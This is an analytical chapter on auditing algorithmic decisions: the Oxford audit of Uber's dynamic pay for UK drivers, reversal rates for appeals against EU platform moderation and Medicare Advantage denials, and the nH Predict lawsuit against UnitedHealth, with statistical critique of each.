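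The drivers' main concern was dynamic pay, which an algorithm sets job by job and which may differ from one worker to the next. Uber used to pay UK drivers a rate for time and distance and keep a fixed commission of 20 per cent, later 25. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's April 2026 report for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, says that Vladimir, a London driver since 2016, could work out his pay in a spreadsheet under that system. In February 2023 Uber announced a new system in London, and drivers say it covered the whole UK by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, taking account of the place, the time, the chance that either side will cancel and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

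Under the fixed commission, a higher fare always meant more money for the driver. That is no longer true, and drivers can't easily see how their pay now relates to the fare. They see their own pay before accepting a trip, but Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. One driver learned from a passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, but he could not tell whether that was typical.

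### From access requests to a dataset

Uber usually answered a request with 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them CSV tables from different parts of its systems. Two researchers regularly spent days in Worker Info Exchange's office working out what the columns meant. They used a guide from Uber, compared the tables with drivers' weekly earnings reports, and asked drivers and organisers whether their interpretation made sense.

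A trip history can reveal where a driver lives and when they are away, so the researchers limited who could see it. They wrote a program to clean the files on a single office laptop that only one senior member of staff could use. Before any data went to Oxford, another program removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's Uber number with a code. This pseudonymisation let the researchers follow the same driver from year to year without knowing who it was, while Worker Info Exchange could still identify the driver if necessary.

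Calculating the take rate was harder because Uber listed fares in one table and payments to drivers in another, without a trip number to connect them. The researchers matched the two by time. If a trip ended at 6.42 pm and a payment appeared at that moment, they treated it as the pay for that trip. The method did not work for refunds of costs such as London's congestion charge, because their timing did not correspond to a particular trip.

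Fifteen drivers helped choose the questions in a session a few months after dynamic pricing began. The researchers showed them simple charts of their data, including one with two lines for hourly pay. One line used Uber's definition of working time, which starts when a driver accepts a trip and ends when the passenger gets out. The other also counted time logged in and waiting for a trip, as an employment tribunal had in the case that reached the UK Supreme Court. Drivers called the second "the real line". They also asked about Uber's cut, their waiting times and whether refusing trips cost them work. Without their advice, an outsider might have accepted Uber's definition of working time and missed much of the change in pay.

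### Lower pay and longer waits

In the year before dynamic pricing, drivers earned an average of £22.20 an hour including waiting time, adjusted for inflation. In the year after, they earned £19.06, a fall of 14 per cent. Under Uber's definition of working time, their hourly earnings fell by 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91. All of these figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

A rough calculation from the averages suggests that longer waits reduced hourly pay much more than lower pay for the time spent working on trips. At the earlier averages, a driver who is logged in for ten hours earns £222, which is six hours' pay at £37.01, so she waits for about four hours. At the later averages, she earns £190.60, which is 5.3 hours' pay at £35.91, so she waits for 4.7 hours. If she had stayed as busy as before, the lower rate would have cost her less than £7. The other £25 or so of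 her loss comes from about 40 more minutes of waiting.

Binns and colleagues also found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Drivers in the session blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Waiting drivers cost Uber very little, because it pays them nothing until they accept a trip. If extra recruits caused the longer waits, returning to the old pay formula would not shorten the waits.

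Averages for all drivers can also change because different people are driving, so the researchers looked separately at 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after. Their average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21.

The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although it is only 8 per cent. The researchers probably did not adjust these two figures for inflation, which would explain the mismatch. If so, the real fall was larger, and some of the 21 apparent winners were also worse off after inflation. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says in *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025) that longer-serving drivers lost 8 to 16 per cent of their income. The two ends of that range may be the same fall before and after adjustment.

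Binns and colleagues also plotted the monthly pay of the winners and losers. The lines stayed close until February 2023, then separated, and moved somewhat closer again towards the end of 2024. The researchers take this as evidence of growing inequality, but they had sorted the drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, so some separation was bound to appear. Sorting drivers the same way around a date when Uber changed nothing would show how much separation the sorting produces by itself, and so how much of the gap the new system could explain. The count of 93 losers to 21 winners is better evidence that most of these drivers lost.

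It is unclear why some drivers gained. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) describes the better-paid drivers as mainly newer or part-time. Drivers who joined after the change did earn higher rates, but among the 114 drivers, the researchers found no clear difference in experience or hours between those who gained and those who lost.

### How a stable average hid a larger cut

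Uber says that its share of fares has been stable for years. The audit found that Uber's mean share did stay at 25 per cent, but its median share per driver rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and only 46 per cent of drivers still kept an average of at least three-quarters of the fare. On individual trips, Uber often kept 40 to 50 per cent and sometimes more than half. On others, it paid the driver more than the fare.

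The five invented trips below have the same mean and median as the audit.

| Passenger's fare | Driver's pay with a 25% commission | Uber's new take rate | Uber keeps | Driver's new pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £10 | £7.50 | −5% | −£0.50 | £10.50 |
| £15 | £11.25 | 20% | £3.00 | £12.00 |
| £20 | £15.00 | 29% | £5.80 | £14.20 |
| £25 | £18.75 | 36% | £9.00 | £16.00 |
| £30 | £22.50 | 45% | £13.50 | £16.50 |
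| Total £100 | £75.00 | Mean 25% | £30.80 | £69.20 |

The mean of the five take rates is still 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £30.80 of the £100 instead of £25. A mean of percentages gives a £10 fare the same weight as a £30 one, so a small loss for Uber on a cheap trip can cancel out a large gain on an expensive one. A driver can find her share of the passengers' money by dividing her total pay by the total fares, which here gives 69 per cent.

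Binns and colleagues use this pattern to explain why Uber was making more from each driver. They calculated Uber's surplus, which is the revenue from an hour of a driver's time on trips minus the driver's pay. The surplus rose 38 per cent, from an average of £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The surplus isn't profit, because Uber also pays for staff, infrastructure and other overheads.

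The 38 per cent figure probably overstates the real increase, because the paper does not mention adjusting the surplus for inflation. UK prices rose sharply between the two periods, and a fixed percentage commission would have brought in more pounds as fares rose. If prices rose by 25 per cent, for example, £8.47 in the earlier period would be equivalent to £10.59 in the later one, and the real increase would be about 10 per cent.

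In the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse*, Binns says that drivers earn less per minute the more the customer pays, but the researchers' chart does not establish this. It groups trips by Uber's share of the fare rather than by the fare itself, which can create such a pattern on its own. For example, four trips of equal length could have fares of £16 or £24 and driver pay of £12 or £15, with each combination occurring once. Drivers would average £13.50 at either fare. But Uber's share would be highest on the trip with a £24 fare and £12 of pay, and lowest on the trip with a £16 fare and £15 of pay, so sorting the trips by Uber's share would make pay seem to fall as fares rise. Uber does take a larger share of higher fares, but a driver would not necessarily earn less by accepting them.

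The take rate also depends on how discounts are counted. If Uber values a trip at £20, gives the passenger a £4 discount and pays the driver £14, Uber's share is £6 by the audit's method and £2 by Uber's, which subtracts the discount. Binns and colleagues argue that the full price is Uber's real valuation of the trip, and that Uber chose to give the discount. Their figure is the right one for comparing a driver's pay with the price of her work. Uber's is closer to what the company had left, so the two percentages can differ without either side having miscalculated.

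### Did pay become unpredictable?

Experienced drivers learn which places and times pay well. To test whether dynamic pricing had made that knowledge useless, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, including its distance, duration and time of day. They then tested it on another year's trips. They reasoned that if a model with so much pooled data couldn't predict pay, an individual driver couldn't predict it from experience either.

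They scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The model predicted 2022 pay well when trained on 2021 trips, scoring 0.837, but it scored −54 on 2023 pay when trained on 2022 trips.

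A simple change in rates can produce a negative score, so the score shows that the old pay rule no longer applies but doesn't show that pay has become random. Suppose three trips now pay £8, £12 and £16, and a model trained on the old rates predicts £16, £20 and £24. Each prediction is £8 too high, which gives an R² of −5, yet a driver could correct for the difference after a single shift.

The model's other results support this reading. When Binns and colleagues trained it on 2023 trips, it predicted 2024 pay with a score of 0.886, slightly better than before the change. They acknowledge that drivers may be able to rebuild their knowledge if the system stays the same. They also write that data from before 2022 consistently predicted the new pay badly, but their table contradicts this. Trips from 2019 predicted 2024 pay with a score of 0.833, and trips from 2017 predicted 2023 pay with a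 score of 0.787. These scores suggest that dynamic pricing did not make drivers' earlier knowledge useless.

The scores are also oddly erratic. A model trained on all trips up to 2017 scored 0.69 on 2023 pay, but adding the trips from 2018 lowered the score to −4.5. More data about pay should not lower a score that much, but a change in what a column recorded might, and Uber's fare column changed meaning in February 2022. The paper does not list all the inputs the model used, so this is only a possible explanation for the score of −54. Rerunning the test without any column whose meaning had changed would help settle the question.

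The drivers may still be right about unpredictability, since their complaint is mostly that they don't know what a shift will bring in. Mehmet, a London driver in TUC's report, used to go out to earn a certain amount and now says, "I am leaving it to fate". His income depends on which trips Uber offers him and how long he waits between them. A model can accurately predict a trip's pay from its distance and duration without predicting whether he will be offered the trip. Comparing how much drivers' hourly pay varied from week to week before and after the change would be a better test of his complaint.

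### What access requests cost and what they miss

Access requests are more reliable than the screenshots that Shipt's shoppers pooled in one respect: the data comes straight from the company's systems and covers years of work, so a driver cannot leave out her good weeks. Uber is also legally required to answer the requests, whereas it could block FairFare's link to drivers' accounts.

Such an audit takes considerable work, however. Binns and colleagues say theirs would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's long effort organising drivers and pressing platforms for answers, which often required lawyers and complaints to regulators. By then other drivers had spent years in the Amsterdam courts over access to their data. The project took two years and needed a data transfer agreement, a privacy assessment and approval from the university's ethics committee. The researchers also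 took legal advice on whether Uber could sue over trade secrets, and concluded that the risk was low. They have published their code and data, so another team can check the calculations without repeating this work.

Uber still decides what its files contain. In February 2022 the fare column stopped showing what the passenger paid, and the separate commission charges disappeared. Uber was changing its payment arrangements at the time to comply, in part, with the Supreme Court's ruling on drivers' status. The fare column seemed to return to normal when dynamic pricing began in February 2023, and the researchers confirmed this with drivers and customers. The researchers have no take rates for the year in between.

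That is the worst year to lose because it immediately precedes the change. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* says that Uber had already made its UK commission variable in 2022. If that is right, the take rate may have begun to shift before the date the audit uses, and the audit's baseline year for pay fell partly after the change began.

The sample has problems too. The 258 volunteers are about a quarter of one per cent of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and most work in London. They look broadly similar to other private hire drivers in age and sex, though somewhat younger. But Uber answered the audit's requests after dynamic pricing had begun, and drivers whose pay had just fallen had more reason to sign up, which could exaggerate the losses. The group of 114 also leaves out anyone who gave up driving during 2023 because the pay had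 become too low, which could understate them. The data does not show which bias is stronger.

Even a perfect sample would not prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers may have changed how they worked in response to the new system. The researchers say they cannot separate these causes. The take rates are an exception, since the commission used to be the same on every trip and could only have started to vary because Uber changed the rule.

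### Uber's reply

Uber said it did not recognise the audit's figures. It told TaxiPoint that its UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same months of 2024. It added that drivers can choose when to work and that they receive a weekly summary of what they and Uber got from their trips.

The £1 billion is compatible with the audit. Total earnings can rise while pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer. If 100,000 drivers earn £9,500 each in one quarter and 110,000 earn £9,100 each a year later, the total rises from £950 million to just over £1 billion, while the average driver earns £400 less. Both periods Uber compared also came after it introduced dynamic pricing, so its figure does not show what that change did. Total hours logged in before and after February 2023, which Uber has for every driver, would have been a much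 more relevant answer.

Uber began showing drivers a weekly average take rate around the turn of 2025, several months before Oxford published its audit. This is an improvement, but an average hides the wide variation between trips that the audit found. Uber still does not show British drivers what it kept from each trip.

Worker Info Exchange has also estimated that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year, according to TaxiPoint, but the audit doesn't support that figure. The estimate is based on a rise in Uber's worldwide commission from 20 to 30 per cent. In the UK records, the commission was 25 per cent before the change and averaged 25 per cent afterwards. Even allowing for Uber's larger share of expensive trips, a worldwide percentage is a poor basis for estimating UK losses when better local data is available.

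### Which suspicions the data settled

Drivers were right that Uber sometimes takes half the fare, that they spend more time waiting, and that hourly pay fell in real terms among the drivers in the audit. They could not have established any of this by asking passengers. As with FairFare, though, the trips that made them suspicious were not typical. On most trips, Uber took a smaller share than it did from the driver who received £32 of a £64 fare.

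Some later accounts omit this distinction. The ETUC writes that Uber's commission "often exceeds 50%" of fares, and the TUC writes that Uber takes over half on many trips. According to the paper, drivers frequently received 50 to 60 per cent of the fare, and less than half only in some cases. The TUC also does not mention the audit's most favourable finding for Uber, that the mean was stable.

Several other suspicions remain open, including one driver's fear, raised in the session, that turning down two trips had made the system ignore him. The researchers found that drivers whose pay held up had accepted a slightly higher share of the trips they were offered. Uber may have rewarded them for accepting, or they may have accepted more because they were getting better offers. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare what Uber offered a driver after each refusal with what it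 offered similar drivers nearby.

Mehmet suspects that Uber limits how much he can earn, because his income stays about the same however many hours he works. Drivers' records could show whether hourly pay drops once someone approaches a certain weekly total, but the audit did not report testing this.

The most serious open question is whether Uber pays two drivers differently for the same job because of who they are. The TUC says this appears to be happening. Uber's chief executive gave drivers some reason to think so in a February 2024 call with investors, when he spoke of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver" and of using drivers' behaviour to target trips. But Uber could send different trips to different drivers without paying them differently for the same trip. The access files are weak evidence on this question because two drivers never complete the same trip.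 Outsiders would have to compare the offers shown on several drivers' phones for the same trip, while Uber could check its own records of offers much more easily.

The number of drivers who earn less than the minimum wage is also uncertain. TaxiPoint reports that many do after costs, but the audit did not measure individual drivers' costs. A driver who earns the average of £19.06 before fuel, insurance and car payments could end up well above the minimum or below it, depending on what they pay for their car.

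### From the audit to a court claim

The audit soon became evidence in a campaign to end dynamic pay. The TUC, which calls the audit the most comprehensive evidence on the subject in the UK, wants the government to stop the practice, reform employment status and give unions collective rights to workers' data, including the right to pool it. Its report adds the experiences of 11 workers. Khurram, another London driver, told Sharp that he now works 12 hours a day instead of 10, and described an offer of £90 for a 240-mile round trip between Heathrow and Birmingham. These accounts show how lower and less certain pay affects people, which the trip records cannot show. They are not fully independent confirmation of the audit, because Worker Info Exchange supplied both the drivers' data and some of the material for the TUC's report.

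In November 2025 the organisation's international arm sent Uber a formal letter before action. It demanded a return to transparent pay-setting under human supervision, according to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*. The ETUC invited its member unions to help collect drivers' data in other countries. The group filed its collective claim in Amsterdam on 2 September 2026. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, the claim relies on Article 22 of the GDPR, arguing that the software's decisions about pay and work significantly affect drivers. It also challenges Uber's use of drivers' data to train its algorithms.

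A pay cut on a single trip may be too small to fall under Article 22, but the claim concerns years of such decisions. A litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the case. According to Worker Info Exchange International, if the case succeeds and Uber does not have to cover the funder's fee, drivers could lose up to 25 per cent of their compensation, or 22.5 per cent if they belong to a union.

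The claimants commissioned new estimates from Oxera, an economics consultancy, based on UK and Dutch drivers' data. According to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026), Oxera found that 66.7 per cent of UK drivers had lost income, on average £5,337 a year. In the Netherlands, 48 per cent had lost an average of €7,508. TaxiPoint reports that real hourly pay fell by £3.44 for the affected UK drivers. This is close to the £3.14 that Binns and colleagues found, but their figure covers all the drivers in their data, while Oxera's covers only those who lost income.

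The new averages may be the right starting point for compensating drivers who lost pay, but they do not show how dynamic pay affected drivers as a whole. In the Netherlands, more than half of drivers were not in that group, and the press reports do not state how much any of them gained. Pay varies from year to year under any system, so some drivers would have earned less even if Uber had changed nothing.

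Uber categorically rejects the allegations. It told the news agency AFP that drivers see a trip's destination and pay before deciding whether to take it, and are free to refuse. It repeated that its percentage had been stable and that most of the money goes to drivers. The audit's mean take rate is consistent with both of these last statements, but the claim is about how Uber sets pay for individual trips and whether drivers lost money as a result.

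To win compensation for lost pay, the claimants will probably have to show what drivers would have earned if Uber had followed the law. Drivers' files contain only what they did earn. Uber may hold better evidence. It introduced dynamic pricing in London before the rest of the UK, but has not published the exact dates for each region. With those dates and complete pay records, an economist could compare the pay of drivers on the new system with that of drivers still on the old one in the same weeks.

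## What appeal figures reveal: content moderation and health insurance

Uber's drivers needed years of access requests to measure how its software had affected their pay. Social media platforms in the EU and private Medicare insurers in the US, by contrast, must report how many decisions people appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. These counts run to millions, far more than volunteers could collect. But it is easy to mistake the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer overturns, for an error rate.

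### How users in the EU challenge a platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a notice explaining why, including which rule it applied and whether it used software to find the content or make the decision. The user can then complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the review to software alone. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. heise online's *50 million times right* reports that objections to a ban often went unheard before the DSA.

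The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds a higher rate of 39.1 per cent, with decisions reversed at least in part in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without their outcomes. Depending on those outcomes, the overall rate could be between 28 and 56 per cent.

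The reversal rate, which Maynard calls the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate, was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46.2 per cent at TikTok and 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN. Such wide differences may have more to do with who complains than with how well each company moderates. Suppose two platforms each wrongly remove 100 posts, and all the affected users complain and win. If one platform also rejects 100 unfounded complaints and the other rejects 900, their reversal rates are 50 and 10 per cent, although both made the same number of mistakes. YouTube evidently believes it receives many weak complaints, since it issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" ones in those six months.

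Neither the Commission's total nor Maynard's separates decisions made by software from decisions made by people. Platforms have this information, because they must include it in each notice. Without that breakdown, a reversal rate of 30 per cent could come from poor software and careful staff, or the reverse.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it asks the platform for the disputed content, and its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the body may decide in the user's favour by default. The platform must engage in good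 faith but does not have to follow the decision.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the body decided more than 10,000 disputes.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

When the appeals body's staff saw the content, they overturned 59 per cent of the platforms' decisions. The figure rises to 88 per cent if it includes defaults, where the user wins because the platform did not provide the content. A default does not show whether the original decision was wrong, and neither does the judgment that six Uber drivers won in Amsterdam when Uber did not appear.

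Platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. Default decisions probably explain this high rate, if the platforms counted them as losses. This is a simpler explanation than the two Maynard considers, that only the strongest cases reach outside bodies or that platforms review their own decisions too generously. The European Commission gives a much lower figure of 52 per cent for disputes closed in the first half of 2025, close to what Appeals Centre Europe finds when it can see the content.

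The defaults mostly concern suspended accounts, which are the disputes closest to the deactivation of drivers and couriers. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes over suspensions, but it received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The few suspensions they documented may be the easiest to defend, so a third is a poor estimate of the overturn rate for the rest.

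Selection can also push the overturn rate up. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70 per cent of decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and 84 per cent in disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group that works on online safety. But digiQ chose posts that it believed broke the rules, so its success shows that platforms missed a good deal of hate speech in Slovak, but not what share they missed. According to Appeals Centre Europe, most of these posts had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed at all. A platform would need to know which had happened to decide whether to improve its filters or hire more Slovak-speaking staff.

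### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits. They often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a patient has a scan, starts a course of therapy or enters a nursing facility.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, uses data that insurers must submit to the government. In 2024 insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. A partial denial might mean that an insurer approved 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials they reconsidered.

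The figures cover all prior authorisation requests, whether a nurse, a doctor or a program assessed them. The government does not collect the figures by type of service, and KFF does not identify which denials involved software. Most of the 4.1 million denials are therefore not known to be algorithmic, and the 80.7 per cent appeal success rate is not evidence about AI in particular.

### What a reversal rate can prove

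Let *a* be the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and *v* the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every reversal corrects an error and every decision upheld on appeal was right. As a share of all adverse decisions, the known errors are:

Known errors = *a* × *v*

Nobody has reviewed the remaining share, 1 − *a*. None of those decisions might be wrong, or all of them. The true share of errors therefore lies between these limits:

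*a* × *v* ≤ true share of errors ≤ *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*)

Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, 115 were appealed. Insurers reversed 93 of those and upheld 22. Because the other 885 were not appealed, between 93 and 978 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The table shows these limits and those for the insurer Kaiser and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, all based on KFF's figures.

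| Denials | Appealed (*a*) | Reversed on appeal (*v*) | Lowest possible share of errors | Highest possible share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

The distance between the limits is always 1 − *a*, so a higher reversal rate moves both up by the same amount. Even a reversal rate of 100 per cent would leave the error rate almost unknown if few people appealed. The table also gives no basis for ranking the three. Kaiser's reversal rate might be lower because Kaiser makes fewer mistakes or because it is less willing to admit them.

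The limits are even wider for content moderation. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025, while users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies. That is about one dispute for every 1,800 rejections, and some disputes may not have followed a rejected complaint, since the DSA does not require one. The outcomes of those disputes are consistent with almost any error rate among the other rejections.

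Narrowing the limits requires some information about the decisions nobody appealed. The table below uses the Medicare Advantage figures, with different assumed error rates for the 885 of every 1,000 denials that nobody appealed.

| Assumed error rate among denials nobody appealed | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Error rate among all denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 93 | 9% |
| 10% | 181 | 18% |
| 40% | 447 | 45% |
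| 80.7%, the same as on appeal | 807 | 81% |

The last row shows what people assume when they treat the reversal rate as an error rate. Appellants probably aren't a random sample of everyone denied, so the reversal rate may not match the error rate among all denials. A doctor who thinks a denial was correct has little reason to contest it, but some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

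The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded throughout that period. If people had been appealing only the clearest mistakes, the success rate would probably have fallen as more of them appealed. It hardly fell, which suggests that many good cases had been going unappealed. But the services and the insurers' rules may also have changed over those years, and the trend is not direct evidence about the 88.5 per cent of denials that people still did not appeal in 2024.

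A random sample of all denials would be much better evidence. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of such a sample, about 250 prior authorisation denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers from one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Successful appeals amounted to about 6 per cent of all denials that year. If each successful appeal corrected an error, about 8 per cent of the denials nobody appealed were wrong. The sample was small and is now old, but it suggests that the true error rate was much closer to the lower limit than to the reversal rate.

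### When a reversal does not correct an error

The calculation so far assumes that every denial reversed on appeal was an error, which is often untrue. An insurer may deny a request because the doctor forgot to attach a test result, then approve it on appeal once the result arrives. The denial was correct given the information the insurer had. KFF mentions missing documents as a possible reason for the high success rate of appeals, but does not estimate how often they are the cause. If missing documents explained a quarter of the 93 reversals, the known errors would fall from 93 to 70 per 1,000 denials. Those denials could still reveal a fault the insurer could fix, such as a form that leads thousands of doctors to omit the same document.

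Operators may also reverse a decision because reversing it is easier than defending it. Uber, for example, restored Pa Edrissa Manjang's courier account because it could not find the selfie that had supposedly failed verification, but it did not accept at that point that the rejection had been wrong. Some reversals also reflect disagreement over a borderline case. One moderator may see a post as satire and another as abuse, and the first decision is not an error just because the second moderator disagrees.

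Reviewers also uphold some decisions that were wrong. This is a particular risk when an organisation reviews its own decisions, as Medicare Advantage insurers do at the first stage of an appeal. If a fifth of the 22 denials upheld on appeal in every 1,000 were wrong, that would add about four errors that the count of reversals misses. The adjustment is small because insurers uphold so few appealed denials, but the accuracy of the review matters far more at YouTube, which rejects nine complaints in ten.

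### The nH Predict lawsuit

In September 2026 a post spread on social media saying that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, was using an AI with a "90% error rate" to deny care. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traces the figure to a lawsuit filed in November 2023. The lead claimant is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then denied further coverage. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. They blame the denial on a program called nH Predict, but no court has decided whether they are right.

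The program comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. The claimants allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate to decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended, and that employees who did not follow it risked losing their jobs. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they also allege that the company knew the program was inaccurate because patients overturned more than 90 per cent of claim denials on appeal.

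Potter reports that, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures are correct, then of every 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 and won 18, and nobody reviewed the other 9,980. The known errors are 0.18 per cent of all denials, but the true share could be anything up to 99.98 per cent. The two figures therefore neither support nor rule out a 90 per cent error rate. They do support a different claim, that a company could keep issuing wrong denials at little cost because hardly anyone appeals. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the claimants argue that UnitedHealth counted on this because its patients were often too ill or too poorly informed to fight.

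UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process as follows.

1. nH Predict estimates a patient's likely progress, length of stay and needs after discharge.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to plan the discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
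3. At each review, the coordinator can approve a longer stay but cannot deny one. If the coordinator can't establish that the stay is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director.
4. The medical director, a physician, decides under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

The company adds that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023. If so, nH Predict played no part in the UnitedHealth prior authorisation denials that KFF counted for 2024. Those denials made up 12.8 per cent of the company's requests, the highest share of any insurer KFF compared.

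As in the dispute over Uber's fraud team in Krakow, a person's formal approval does not show how much that person decided. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. If staff worked to that target, the estimate could have influenced which cases reached a medical director and when, even if no medical director ever saw the estimate. UnitedHealth's records could help show whether this happened, especially figures on how often medical directors approved the stays referred to them and whether cover ended near the predicted date even for patients who recovered much more slowly than predicted.

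The court has not yet decided any of this. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining question is whether the company followed the rule it had described to its members. The claimants could win even if every denial was medically sound, and a high reversal rate would not by itself show that software had replaced the physicians. One remedy they seek, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), fits this kind of fault because it would compensate members for the extra they paid for their insurance as a result of the alleged misconduct.

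The claimants have since gained access to much more evidence than a patient could get from an appeal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, the data and the tool's rules. The order cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so the increase alone is not enough to tell which of them caused it. Some of the documents go back to 2017, which should help the claimants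 compare practices before and after the change.

The order expressly leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the claimants have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the families sued.

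### Do operators learn from reversals?

A platform normally restores a post or account when it reverses its own decision, but it may not do so when an outside body disagrees with it. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture after Appeals Centre Europe found that it complied with the rules on nudity, and TikTok followed a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. But Appeals Centre Europe also reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from digiQ and two other civil society groups. It overturned the platforms' decisions in 68 per cent of them and knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform then acted. After a Champions League match in March 2026, it told Meta to remove 20 racist comments from Instagram, and several stayed up.

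There is even less evidence about whether platforms change their filters or policies after losing a dispute. Appeals Centre Europe rules on one dispute at a time and makes no general recommendations, so others must find what the cases have in common. The three groups are collecting their decisions for this purpose, and in March 2026 the Centre sent examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks. The DSA lists complying with decisions like the Centre's as one way a large platform can reduce those risks.

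Medicare Advantage offers some indirect evidence on whether insurers learn from successful appeals. If they did, they would make fewer obvious mistakes, and the reversal rate on appeal should fall. It stayed above 80 per cent from 2019 to 2024. The share of requests that insurers denied fell from 7.4 per cent in 2022 to 6.4 per cent in 2023, then rose to 7.7 per cent in 2024. These figures suggest that appeals fix individual cases more than they help insurers avoid repeating errors, although the reversal rate could also stay high because doctors keep forgetting to include documents. UnitedHealth does exempt some providers with a good record from prior authorisation, but KFF does not report whether successful appeals count towards that record.

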